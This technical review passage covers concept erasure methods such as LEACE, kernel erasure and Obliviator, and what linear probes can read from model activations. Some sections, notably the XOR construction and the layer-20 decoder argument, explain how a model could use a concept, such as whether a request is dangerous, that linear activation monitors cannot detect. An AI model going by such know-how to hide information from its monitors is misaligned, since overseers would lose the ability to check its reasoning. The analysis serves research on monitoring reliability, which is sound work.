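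An eraser is less reliable when it is fitted on a small sample. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference between the class means remaining in new data, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of fitting examples. This result applies when the original difference is large compared with the estimation error. The eraser removes the estimated difference between the means, so the estimation errors, which are spread over all d directions, remain.

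With balanced classes, the estimated difference has a variance of roughly 4/n in each whitened direction, so the squared errors over d dimensions add up to about 4d/n, or 0.4 at ten examples per dimension. If the scores are Gaussian, a new probe with unlimited training data could then reach an AUROC of about 0.67. A hundred examples per dimension would lower that to about 0.56, but would require 400,000 labelled examples for an activation with 4,000 dimensions.

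A larger sample does not help if the data distribution changes. In the four-point example, Z = ab is invisible only because a is equally often +1 and −1. Suppose that in deployment a is +1 for 90% of inputs. Then b agrees with Z 90% of the time, so a linear probe can use b to predict Z, even though the network still encodes Z in the same way.

The network can also change after the eraser is fitted. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) studies an encoder that learns to prepare data for transmission without revealing a private attribute. If the eraser stays fixed while the encoder trains, the encoder can move the attribute into directions that the eraser does not touch. The method therefore refits the eraser every five passes through the training data. Even without further training, editing one layer changes the activations in all later layers.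 Belrose and colleagues therefore fit their erasers one layer at a time, each on activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

### Concepts that remain readable within subgroups

Linear guardedness is a property of averages over all inputs, so a concept can be invisible to linear probes overall but detectable by one within a subgroup. Among the four points, the two with a = +1 have b = Z, so a linear probe trained only on them classifies both correctly but misclassifies both points with a = −1.

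He and colleagues show that this kind of leak is sometimes unavoidable. They studied chest X-rays, where the task was to predict a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, which breaks linear guardedness. A guarded score can therefore separate the diagnoses only if its average also depends on the tube within at least one diagnosis. This means that erasing the tube across the whole dataset either removes the linear signal about the diagnosis or leaves the tube linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

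Their experiments support this. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the erased vectors detected them less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Alone, that comparison could be mistaken for evidence of successful erasure.

The BERT biographies may show the same effect. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often the profession classifier recognised one gender than the other within the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. LEACE had equalised the mean vectors of women and men over all professions combined, which does not make the means equal among nurses or among surgeons. One way to look for such leaks is to train a separate linear probe within each class of the main task, as *Operational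 Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) does, alongside a nonlinear probe.

### What a later classifier can recover

Later parts of a network compute with the guarded activation, and their output may reveal the concept to a linear probe. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied the simplest case, in which the next step is a log-linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a linear score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With two possible answers, this is logistic regression.

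Ravfogel and colleagues call a representation log-linearly guarded if log-linear classifiers can extract less than ε bits of V-information about a concept Z from it. They then train a log-linear classifier for another task on the guarded representation, keep only its prediction Ŷ, and ask whether a second classifier can predict Z from Ŷ. The second classifier may succeed because computing Ŷ is a nonlinear step, and nonlinear steps can increase V-information.

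If Ŷ has only two values, the leak stays below ε, assuming the representation is guarded against thresholded linear probes, meaning that no such probe gains ε bits. Ŷ indicates only which side of a plane the activation lies on, so a reader of Ŷ can learn no more than such a probe could learn directly from the activation. The probes used in the proof output just two probabilities, q on one side of the plane and 1 − q on the other.

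Equal means do not guarantee that assumption. In the four-point example, both class means are at the origin, yet the answer to "is a + b greater than 1?" carries 0.31 bits about Z. A second result of Ravfogel and colleagues is stated in terms of accuracy instead of bits. If Z is balanced and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy above 0.5 + ε, the frequency of either answer to such a question differs between the two classes by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier is right 52% of the time, a "yes" can be at most 4 percentage points more common in one class than in the other.

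With more than two answers, this protection can fail completely. Consider four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of the plane, with the same value of Z in opposite quadrants. The four-point example is a special case. Give a classifier four possible answers with the scores

α(a + b), α(−a + b), α(−a − b), α(a − b)

At the corner (1, 1), the logits are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the first answer is the most likely, with a probability of 99.5% when α = 3. Each of the other corners likewise has its own most likely answer, so Ŷ identifies the corner and therefore Z. A second linear classifier that gives a positive weight to the first and third answers and a negative weight to the other two extracts the full 1 bit about Z, whereas linear probes on (a, b) extract none.

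Each of the four scores has the same average in both classes, as linear guardedness requires. The leak comes from choosing the largest score, which is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any number of planes that cut the space into regions, provided each region contains only one value of Z. Even after a concept is erased, which token a language model's output layer scores highest can still depend on Z, although the layer computes each token's score linearly. Earlier researchers had argued that the layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear.

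Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much leaks in practice by using RLACE to remove gender from BERT's final-layer vectors for the same kind of biographies. Log-linear classifiers predicted gender from the resulting vectors at most 2% more accurately than always guessing the majority class. The researchers first trained classifiers to distinguish the professions in each of 15 pairs, and the answers revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers solely to give answers from which a second classifier could predict gender. With two possible answers, these leaked somewhat more than the profession classifiers, because the erasure did not carry over perfectly to held-out data. With four to eight, the second classifier recovered gender almost completely.

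The second set of classifiers shows what a later layer could recover if trained to do so, but a classifier trained only to predict professions might leak less.

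## What survives linear erasure, and what does removing the rest cost?

Linear erasure makes the average activation the same for every value of a concept, but the classes can still differ in every other way, and many nonlinear readers can use those differences. An edit stops every reader only if it makes the activation statistically independent of the concept. Such an edit can remove very little information from the activation in total, but it sets a minimum error rate on any task whose answer correlates with the concept.

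### From equal means to independence

Suppose an activation is a single number h. It is −1 or +1 when the concept is present and −3 or +3 when it is absent, with equal probability in each case. Both classes average 0, so no linear probe beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But h² is 1 in one class and 9 in the other, so a probe that squares h can always identify the class. With several coordinates, the covariances can also differ between classes. In the four-point example, a and b are always equal in one class and always different in the other.

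A quadratic probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. This is a linear probe on a longer vector that lists these quantities, so the theorem about equal means applies to that vector. Quadratic probes therefore fail exactly when the classes have the same mean and covariance matrix.

Higher moments can still differ. Let h be −1 or +1 equally often when the concept is present. When it is absent, let h be 0 half the time and −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. The average of h is 0 and the average of h² is 1 in both classes, so no quadratic probe beats a constant guess. But the average of h⁴ is 1 when the concept is present and 2 when it is absent, and the exact value of h always identifies the class.

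Kernel methods use still longer lists of features. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two activations and equals the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(y) of their feature vectors. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore use the features without computing them. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 gives the quadratic features, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) gives infinitely many.

| Target of erasure | What must match between classes | Readers that fail |
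|---|---|---|
| Linear | Means | Weighted sums of the coordinates |
| Quadratic | Means and covariances | Weighted sums that also include squares and pairwise products |
| Kernel | Averages of the kernel's features | Weighted sums of those features |
| Independence | The whole distribution | All readers |

In the first three rows, "fail" means doing no better than a constant guess under a convex loss. The strength of a kernel target depends on the kernel. Some kernels, called characteristic, have features rich enough that equal averages imply independence.

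Someone who knows the class of every input can reach the quadratic target by applying a separate affine map to each class. Each map whitens its class with that class's own covariance matrix, then gives it a mean and covariance that all classes share. If the classes are Gaussian, this is enough to make the activation independent of the concept, because the mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution.

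### Does kernel erasure protect against other classifiers?

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied linear erasure to kernel features, Φ(x). They trained a projection and a classifier adversarially. The projection removes one direction from Φ(x), and the classifier predicts the concept from what is left. To keep the computation manageable, they approximated each kernel with 1,024 features.

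The projection edits the features, but a network operates on activations, and there may be no activation with exactly the edited features. With a quadratic kernel, for example, the edited entry for h₁² may no longer be the square of the edited entry for h₁. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to turn each original vector into a new one whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

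In tests on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, classifiers with every kernel predicted whether a word was labeled as leaning male or female with over 99% accuracy before erasure. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel.

This protection did not extend to other nonlinear classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings was still right 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser used, and erasers that combined several kernels did no better. Linear classifiers remained weak, at 54% to 65% accuracy.

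The edit barely damaged the word vectors. The correlation between their similarities and human judgments of word similarity was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 after it. But a small neural network could still predict gender from the edited vectors almost perfectly, so these figures don't measure the damage that fully removing gender would cause.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why linearly erasing a concept from nonlinear features can leave information about it behind. Linear readers of those features can no longer recover the concept, but a reader that first applies another nonlinear step may still do so. The erasure would guarantee that the features are independent of the concept only if their distribution were approximately Gaussian.

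### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims directly for independence between the activation and the concept, measuring dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). To compute HSIC, one finds the function f of the activation and the function g of the concept with the largest covariance, then the next such pair, and so on, and adds up the squared covariances. If the activation and the concept are independent, all of these covariances are zero. With characteristic kernels, an HSIC of zero also implies independence.

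The functions must be smooth, because some sufficiently jagged function would fit any finite sample by chance. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

where K and L are n × n tables of the similarities between activations and between concept labels, and H subtracts averages. Obliviator then repeats three steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The same loss rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original activation, the encoder's current input and, if available, the labels of a task that the activation should still support.
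2. Among smooth functions of the encoder's output, find those that have zero covariance with the concept and the largest covariance with the things to preserve. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no gradient descent.
3. Use the values of these functions as the input to a new encoder.

The process repeats until nonlinear probes do little better than always guessing the most common class. The repetition matters because, when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with the same loss, accuracy on both the concept and the task fell at first and then oscillated, and the concept was never fully removed.

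Their tests also show that a weak probe can easily make an erasure look successful. After one such single-step erasure, neural-network probes performed at chance, while a support vector machine (a kernel classifier) still reached about 80%. After the second step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes did about as well as the support vector machine, so they had earlier failed to learn information that was still present. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the best result from ten probes of both kinds.

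### The measured cost

Akbari and colleagues tested how correlations in the data affect the accuracy lost to erasure. They erased race from vectors that represent tweets, using dialect as a stand-in for race, and measured how well happy tweets could still be told from sad ones. In the most skewed version of the data, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives the sentiment accuracy, in percent, as erasure lowered the accuracy of the race probes.

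| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Erasure cost less than one percentage point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and almost 15 points with the strongest skew.

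Some of the damage done by removing a concept comes from the erasure method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder together with a decoder. The decoder receives the encoder's output and the concept label, and reconstructs the original activation from them. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the encoder's output and the concept. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept without making the reconstruction worse.

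They compared the methods on BERT's vectors for short biographies. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was about 74% with their method and about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels. This is the developers' own comparison, but the gap of at least 13 points suggests that much of Obliviator's loss on these vectors was avoidable.

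The loss of accuracy also depends on the model that produced the vectors. On the same biographies, Obliviator reduced profession accuracy only slightly for vectors from the language model DeepSeek, provided it could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects dependencies the particular model has learned, which may not match those in the real world.

### How much information can perfect erasure leave?

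In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) asked how much information about the original activation an eraser can keep while removing all information about a concept. Let A be the original activation, Z the concept and A′ the edited activation, which the eraser computes from A alone. The problem is to maximise the mutual information I(A′; A) subject to I(A′; Z) = 0.

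Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible activations, more of them than values of the concept. They also assume that no activation occurs with two different values of the concept, so A determines Z. The information that A′ carries about A then splits into the information about Z and the information about A once Z is known:

I(A′; A) = I(A′; Z) + I(A′; A | Z) = 0 + I(A′; A | Z) ≤ H(A | Z)

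Because A determines Z, the limit H(A | Z) equals H(A) − H(Z). Perfect erasure therefore removes at least H(Z) bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no concept that holds for half of all inputs. If the activation has an entropy of 10 bits, perfect erasure of such a concept can keep at most 9.

An eraser that keeps more must leak some information about the concept. Chowdhury and colleagues take bounds on this leak from earlier work on privacy. In the same example, an eraser that keeps 9.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about the concept, and the best such eraser leaks at most 0.95 bits. Even a crude eraser that passes on the activation 95% of the time and outputs a blank otherwise leaks only 0.95 bits.

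An eraser can reach the limit of H(A | Z) only if A′ and Z together determine A. If the eraser uses no randomness, it must then map the activations of each class one-to-one onto the same set of outputs, and each output must have the same probability in every class. This is possible only if the classes have the same list of activation probabilities, up to order. Two activations with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in one class can match two with 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, but not two with 0.5 each.

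This condition holds when the data combine the concept with an independent remainder and both can be recovered from the activation. Simai and colleagues assume that the data have this structure and prove that their method reaches the limit if its reconstruction is perfect and its output is independent of the concept. Training guarantees neither. The assumption is also demanding, since gender and profession, for example, are correlated in the biographies.

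An eraser that adds randomness can reach the limit for other distributions too. Suppose the concept is present in half of all inputs and always produces the same activation, while inputs without it produce one of two others with equal probability. If the concept is absent, the eraser outputs a bit identifying which of the two activations occurred. If the concept is present, it outputs a random bit. Both values of the bit are equally likely whether or not the concept is present, so the output reveals nothing about the concept. It still carries 0.5 bits about the activation, which equals H(A | Z). An eraser without randomness would have to give every input the same output, so it would preserve no information about the activation.

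Chowdhury and colleagues build their erasers with minimum entropy couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution with two given distributions as its marginals. The coupling with the lowest entropy makes the two variables as informative about each other as possible. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. They report that the resulting erasers reached the theoretical limits in experiments and outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real data, including representations from GPT-4.

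### When the task depends on the concept

Losing even one bit can hurt a task that needs it. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound gives the resulting minimum error. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no task is "yes" for 70% of inputs with the concept and 30% of inputs without it. A classifier that predicts from an activation independent of the concept must answer "yes" equally often in both groups, say with frequency q.

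In a group where a fraction p of the correct answers are "yes", the error rate is at least |q − p|, because only wrong answers can make the two frequencies differ. Adding the error rates of the two groups gives

err₁ + err₀ ≥ |q − 0.7| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.4

For general base rates p₁ and p₀, the minimum is |p₁ − p₀|. If the groups are equally large, no classifier in the example can exceed 80% accuracy, however much other information the activation contains.

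A classifier can reach this limit, for example with 100 inputs in each group and q = 0.5. In the group with the concept, the correct answer is "yes" for 70 inputs, and the classifier answers "yes" for only 50 of those and "no" for the rest of the group. In the group without the concept, the correct answer is "yes" for 30 inputs, and the classifier answers "yes" for all of those and for 20 inputs where the correct answer is "no". It makes 20 errors in each group, so the two error rates sum to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

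The bound partly explains Obliviator's results. When half of the happy tweets and half of the sad tweets are in each dialect, the base rates are equal and the minimum error is zero, which is consistent with Obliviator's loss of less than one point. With the 80% skew and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the base rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and full independence would limit accuracy to 70% on data with the same skew. Obliviator's accuracy of 57.8% is well below that limit, even though probes could still predict race slightly better than chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which biases the HSIC estimate and makes a good solution harder to find.

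### Erased overall but readable within each task class

The classifier with 20 errors per group also leaks the concept to anyone who knows the correct answers. Half of its answers are "yes" in both groups, so the answers alone reveal nothing about the concept. But among inputs whose correct answer is "yes", it gets 71% right in the group with the concept and 100% in the other, so its mistakes reveal information about the concept.

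He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this while keeping the edited activation useful. The argument about average scores in the chest X-rays also applies when the score is fully independent of the concept. If the task label correlates with the concept, such a score can carry information about the label only if it also carries information about the concept within at least one label class.

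In their X-ray measurements, the best attacker who saw only the vectors edited by LEACE, a linear erasure method, still predicted whether a patient had a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.804. Knowing only whether the patient has a collapsed lung gives 0.886. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker reached 0.771 after erasure, down from 0.870 before. A linear attacker reached 0.606, so some of this leak was linear.

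LEACE also lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. He et al. avoided most of this loss with a variant that equalises the mean vectors of patients with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, which kept the diagnosis probe at 0.865. Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis was about the same as with LEACE, at 0.767. However, the variant does not provide overall linear guardedness, so the edited vectors still reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does.

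Another method, SPLINCE, equalises the overall means while preserving the covariance between the activation and the task label. It cannot resolve the conflict, because the preserved linear signal about the diagnosis forces a linear leak within at least one diagnosis. Linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE performed almost exactly as they did after LEACE. An eraser that subtracts the overall mean difference from the vectors of patients with a tube raised the AUROC of a neural-network attacker within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 above its value on the unedited vectors.

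He and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. After LEACE, linear attackers were close to chance on new images, with average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, but neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Within task classes, the best attackers reached 0.860 to 0.900. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly correlated, so the high AUROCs are mainly due to nonlinear information that LEACE does not remove.

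### Can a network hide a concept and still use it?

Zhao and Gordon's argument also works when the activation is only nearly independent of the concept. Let t be the total variation distance between the activations with and without the concept. The frequencies of "yes" in the two groups can then differ by at most t, so

err₁ + err₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − t

If the base rates in the two groups are 0.7 and 0.3 and the network makes 5% errors in each group, then t is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the best classifier on the activations detects the concept with a balanced accuracy of at least 65%.

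A network therefore cannot hide a concept from every reader of its activations if its outputs differ between inputs with and without the concept. The exception is an output that depends on the concept only in combination with a secret, such as the random bit K in the earlier example. But if a later layer uses the secret to recover the concept, the secret must be among that layer's inputs, so a monitor that reads all of those inputs also receives the secret.

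Information hidden from only a limited family of readers can still be used. In the chest X-rays, LEACE removed much of the diagnostic information available to linear probes, but a neural-network probe's AUROC for the diagnosis fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The MLPs in a transformer's later layers could in principle also use information that a linear monitor misses. A quadratic monitor can miss usable information too. In the example where h is −1 or +1 in one class and 0, −√2 or +√2 in the other, a few hidden units can distinguish the classes by testing whether the absolute value of h is close to 1.

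## Must information that a model uses become linearly readable at some layer?

Information that a model uses does not have to become linearly readable at any layer. A transformer computes the score of each output token as a weighted sum of the entries in its last activation, so those scores are linearly readable from that activation. But a concept can change the scores without ever becoming linearly readable itself. Concepts that models use often take a linear form, and several papers try to explain why, but none proves that they must.

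### Where a transformer reads its activations linearly

A linear interface is a place where a network multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix. The most important ones in a transformer are the map to output tokens, the value-output maps of the attention heads, and the first matrix of each MLP.

The map to output tokens, also called the unembedding, gives each token t the score w_t·h, where h is the final activation. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so for any two tokens

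log [p(yes) / p(no)] = (w_yes − w_no)·h

The right-hand side is a linear probe. If an observer can infer Z from which of these two tokens the model scores higher, this probe can predict Z equally well. Most models rescale h just before the unembedding, but dividing a vector by its size doesn't change which of the two scores is higher.

This guarantee does not extend to three or more tokens. The highest-scoring token can reveal Z even when no linear probe predicts Z better than a constant guess under a convex loss, as in the earlier example with four clusters of activations.

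An attention head multiplies the vector at each position it can see by a fixed matrix and adds up the results with weights α:

head output = Σ_j α_j W_O W_V h_j

The matrix W_O W_V limits how much a head can copy, to at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B. But a head can copy a concept without making it linearly readable. If it copies two signs a and b to another position, the copy also determines their product ab, which is still just as invisible to linear probes. Attention can also compute products, because the weights α_j depend on scores that multiply coordinates of one vector by coordinates of another.

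In a standard MLP, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A single neuron therefore works like a linear probe. Together, a few neurons can read things that no linear probe can. For signs a and b,

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 = ab

Two neurons are thus enough to compute the product, and the MLP can write it to the residual stream as a linearly readable coordinate.

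### The invariant subspace theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that these interfaces explain why linear probes succeed. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem concerns what they call communicable features. A feature f assigns a value to each context, meaning a text and a position in it. To be communicable through the unembedding matrix W_U, it must meet two conditions. At least two contexts must share a value, and there must be weights φ and a function g such that, for every context c,

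φ·W_U h(c) = g(f(c))

(The equation also holds trivially when φ is zero, so g has to give different values of f different scores.)

The proof combines φ and W_U into one vector, w_f = W_Uᵀφ. The score w_f·h(c) then depends only on the feature's value, so if two contexts share that value, the difference between their activations is orthogonal to w_f. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the part of the activation relevant to f lies in the same subspace in every context. They argue that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only a single direction.

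The theorem's second condition assumes that a linear reader can recover the feature, so the theorem shows where such a feature lies, not that every feature a model uses is linearly readable. In the four-point example, w₁a + w₂b is a function of the product ab only when both weights are zero. A linear interface that reads a and b therefore cannot communicate the product, and the theorem does not apply to it.

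The theorem also doesn't rule out other copies of the feature. An activation might contain Z linearly along w_f and again, as a product, in coordinates that w_f ignores. The proof splits each activation into a relevant part with the right score and an irrelevant part orthogonal to w_f. It describes this split as unique, but moving any vector orthogonal to w_f from one part to the other leaves the score unchanged. The split is unique only if the relevant part has to lie along w_f, and then that part covers only what w_f reads and may miss other information about Z. For the unembedding, the result concerns only the last layer.

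Saurez and colleagues also claim that a token's own activation gives the direction of the associated feature. For example, the activation of "France" should point in the direction that identifies "the country of the Eiffel Tower". To test this, they classified descriptions by comparing them with the activations of class names, without training a classifier. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head for each task reached 84% on six classes of animals, 83% on five countries and 52% on six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, the best of 144 heads reached only 25% on the animals, where chance is 17%. The LLaMA results support a shared direction for some familiar categories, but they do not show that the architecture requires one.

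### What happens without a linear readout?

Saurez and colleagues tested their explanation by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting its training affect the transformer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems and the linear probe about 20%.

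Chance accuracy is about 1% with 97 possible answers, so the answers were partly linearly readable. But the MLP used much information that the probe could not extract.

In some runs with other random seeds, the model arranged numbers around circles, which researchers call a Fourier representation. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. To see why a circle helps, suppose the answer x lies at angle θ_x and give each candidate c the score

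cos θ_c cos θ_x + sin θ_c sin θ_x = cos(θ_x − θ_c)

This score is a weighted sum of the coordinates cos θ_x and sin θ_x, and it is highest when c = x. A linear probe can therefore find the answer by picking the candidate c with the highest score.

Saurez and colleagues do not give the number of seeds, so it is unclear how often training found the circular solution. But one run with a large gap is enough to show that a network can use information that a linear probe at the same layer mostly cannot read. Language models end in a linear unembedding, but several nonlinear layers separate a middle layer from the output, so a monitor there is in much the same position as the probe in this experiment.

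### The later layers are a decoder

In a model with 32 layers, the last twelve layers and the unembedding turn the activations at layer 20 into the output, so together they decode whatever the output reveals. This is the data processing bound with a specific decoder in place of an ideal one. A probe at layer 20 can recover anything about Z that an observer can recover from the output, provided the probe is as deep as the rest of the network and has access to all the positions the network uses.

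The probe therefore never needs to be deeper than the rest of the network plus whatever reads Z from the output. If the choice between two tokens reveals Z, a linear probe is enough at the last layer, and one transformer block followed by a linear probe is enough one layer earlier. But at layer 20, the guarantee may require all twelve remaining blocks. This probe needs no training because it is the rest of the model itself, but using it means running the model to the end, which defeats the purpose of a low-compute monitor.

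*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. The method uses a question, such as whether an image contains a concept, and approximates the language decoder's response to it by a linear function averaged over a set of images. This gives a linear probe that needs no labels. In its basic form, however, the approximation did not faithfully reproduce the model's answers, because its constant term acted as a prior probability for each answer. A linear approximation of the decoder may therefore fail even when the decoder itself can answer the question.

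### A used concept that is never linear

The decoder argument covers only what the output reveals, and an output can depend on a concept without revealing it, as in the earlier example with the random bit K. Suppose the model outputs c XOR x, where c is the concept and x is an unrelated bit. The value of c XOR x must be linearly readable at the final layer, but c need not be linearly readable at any layer.

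To see this, write the bits as signs, so that XOR becomes multiplication (up to a change of sign). Let c be the product ab of two random signs, and let the output be y = cx = abx. The obvious way to compute y is to multiply a by b first, which would make c a linear coordinate. But a network can also compute ax at one layer and multiply it by b at the next:

| After | Coordinates in the residual stream | Output of the best linear probe for c = ab |
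|---|---|---|
| The input | a, b, x | Constant guess |
| The first layer | a, b, x, ax | Constant guess |
| The second layer | a, b, x, ax, abx | Constant guess |

If the signs a, b and x are independent and balanced, then all three signs and the products ax and abx have zero covariance with c = ab, so c is linearly guarded at every layer. But flipping b flips both c and the answer.

If c is what makes a request dangerous, the model's answer depends on whether the request is dangerous, but no linear monitor on these activations detects the danger under a convex loss. This is true even if we describe the network as using a and b separately and treat c as only a label that an outside observer gives to their product.

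Like the four-point example, this one depends on balanced inputs. If x is usually +1, a linear probe can predict c from y after the second layer, though still not after the first.

A model trained on games of Othello is a real case with the same structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour is the XOR of its ownership and which player is to move. The model has to predict legal moves, which depend on which stones belong to the player to move. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

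### Why linear forms are common anyway

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but reject it as a universal law.

Linear probes may work well because information stored in nonlinear forms is hard for a network to use. Fel and colleagues attribute to Gorton (2026) the claim that this difficulty holds for models that read their features linearly. They prove a version of the claim for a final linear readout, which cannot use a concept stored only as a product. If a concept has its own direction, every later neuron and attention head can read it directly. If it is stored only as the product ab, the network must first use neurons to decode it. If the network writes the result to the residual stream,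 the concept becomes linearly readable there. The network can avoid making it readable by decoding ab in the same step that uses it, as when an MLP computes abx directly from the sum a + b + x, but it then has to repeat the decoding for each new use.

This makes linear forms more efficient, especially for concepts with many uses, but not necessary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that a next layer with d₂ neurons consists of only d₂ linear probes. The paper also shows that the preceding layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, and therefore suggests that each layer does more than pick out individual features. A neuron that responds to a mixture of concepts does not necessarily make any one of them readable.

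Linear readability can also arise without training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) converted pairs of random numbers into 256 cosines with a fixed random map and fed these into an untrained two-layer network. With about 100 units, linear regression on the network's output recovered the original numbers almost perfectly. A rich enough set of random nonlinear features lets a linear reader approximate any suitably smooth function of the input.

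Training changed how prominent the two numbers were. At a width of 1,024, they linearly accounted for about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's output, but over 99% after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Since a probe can also succeed on an untrained network, its success is weak evidence that the model has learned to represent a concept. This helps monitoring, because a monitor works just as well if the concept became readable by accident. But the simulation involved two smooth quantities, and a complicated concept may need more random features than a real layer has.

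Linear probes can also read some information from some well-known nonlinear representations. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest, so a linear probe can detect Mondays. But no line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the two groups alternate around the circle.

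### How much does the output determine about the last layer?

We have more theory about the last layer than about any other, because its activations feed directly into the softmax. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) shows that, for a large family of models, the learned representations are determined up to a linear transformation.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose two models have final activations h(x) and h′(x) of the same dimension d, and give the same probabilities to every token on every input. Their log probability ratios must then agree, so for each token t and a fixed reference token 0,

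(w_t − w_0)·h(x) = (w′_t − w′_0)·h′(x)

Choose d tokens and stack their difference vectors as the rows of matrices L and L′, which gives L h(x) = L′ h′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x)

Each activation is therefore an invertible linear function of the other, so for any linear probe on one there is an equally good linear probe on the other.

This means that if training leaves the output probabilities exactly unchanged, it cannot hide a linearly readable concept at the last layer from a refitted linear probe. The old probe may fail because its weights no longer match the activations. The theorem does not establish which concepts were linearly readable to begin with, and in the XOR network c stays linearly unreadable after any such transformation.

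Exact equality is a strong requirement, because two models could behave almost identically and still differ in what a linear probe can read. This could happen if the difference vectors w_t − w_0 all have very small components along some direction, since the activation can then change a lot along it with little effect on the probabilities. The paper's result also holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, although in its experiments the representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as models and datasets grew.

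Lee and colleagues describe later proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues that also support linear structure, but only in the last layer, because they model the output as a softmax over weighted sums of the activation. They also describe later tests of image classifiers by Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in which linear decoders on the second-to-last layer predicted attributes such as an object's size or position significantly better than chance. These tests rely on assumptions about how the underlying attributes are distributed.

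In language models, however, linear probes tend to work best at middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that sentiment probes perform best there and get worse towards the final layers, and that one broad study found the 15th of 28 layers to be best. They consider the reason an open problem. The proofs do not cover middle layers, so developers who place monitors there are relying on a pattern seen in experiments.

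### Can a model be steered towards an answer that no probe can read?

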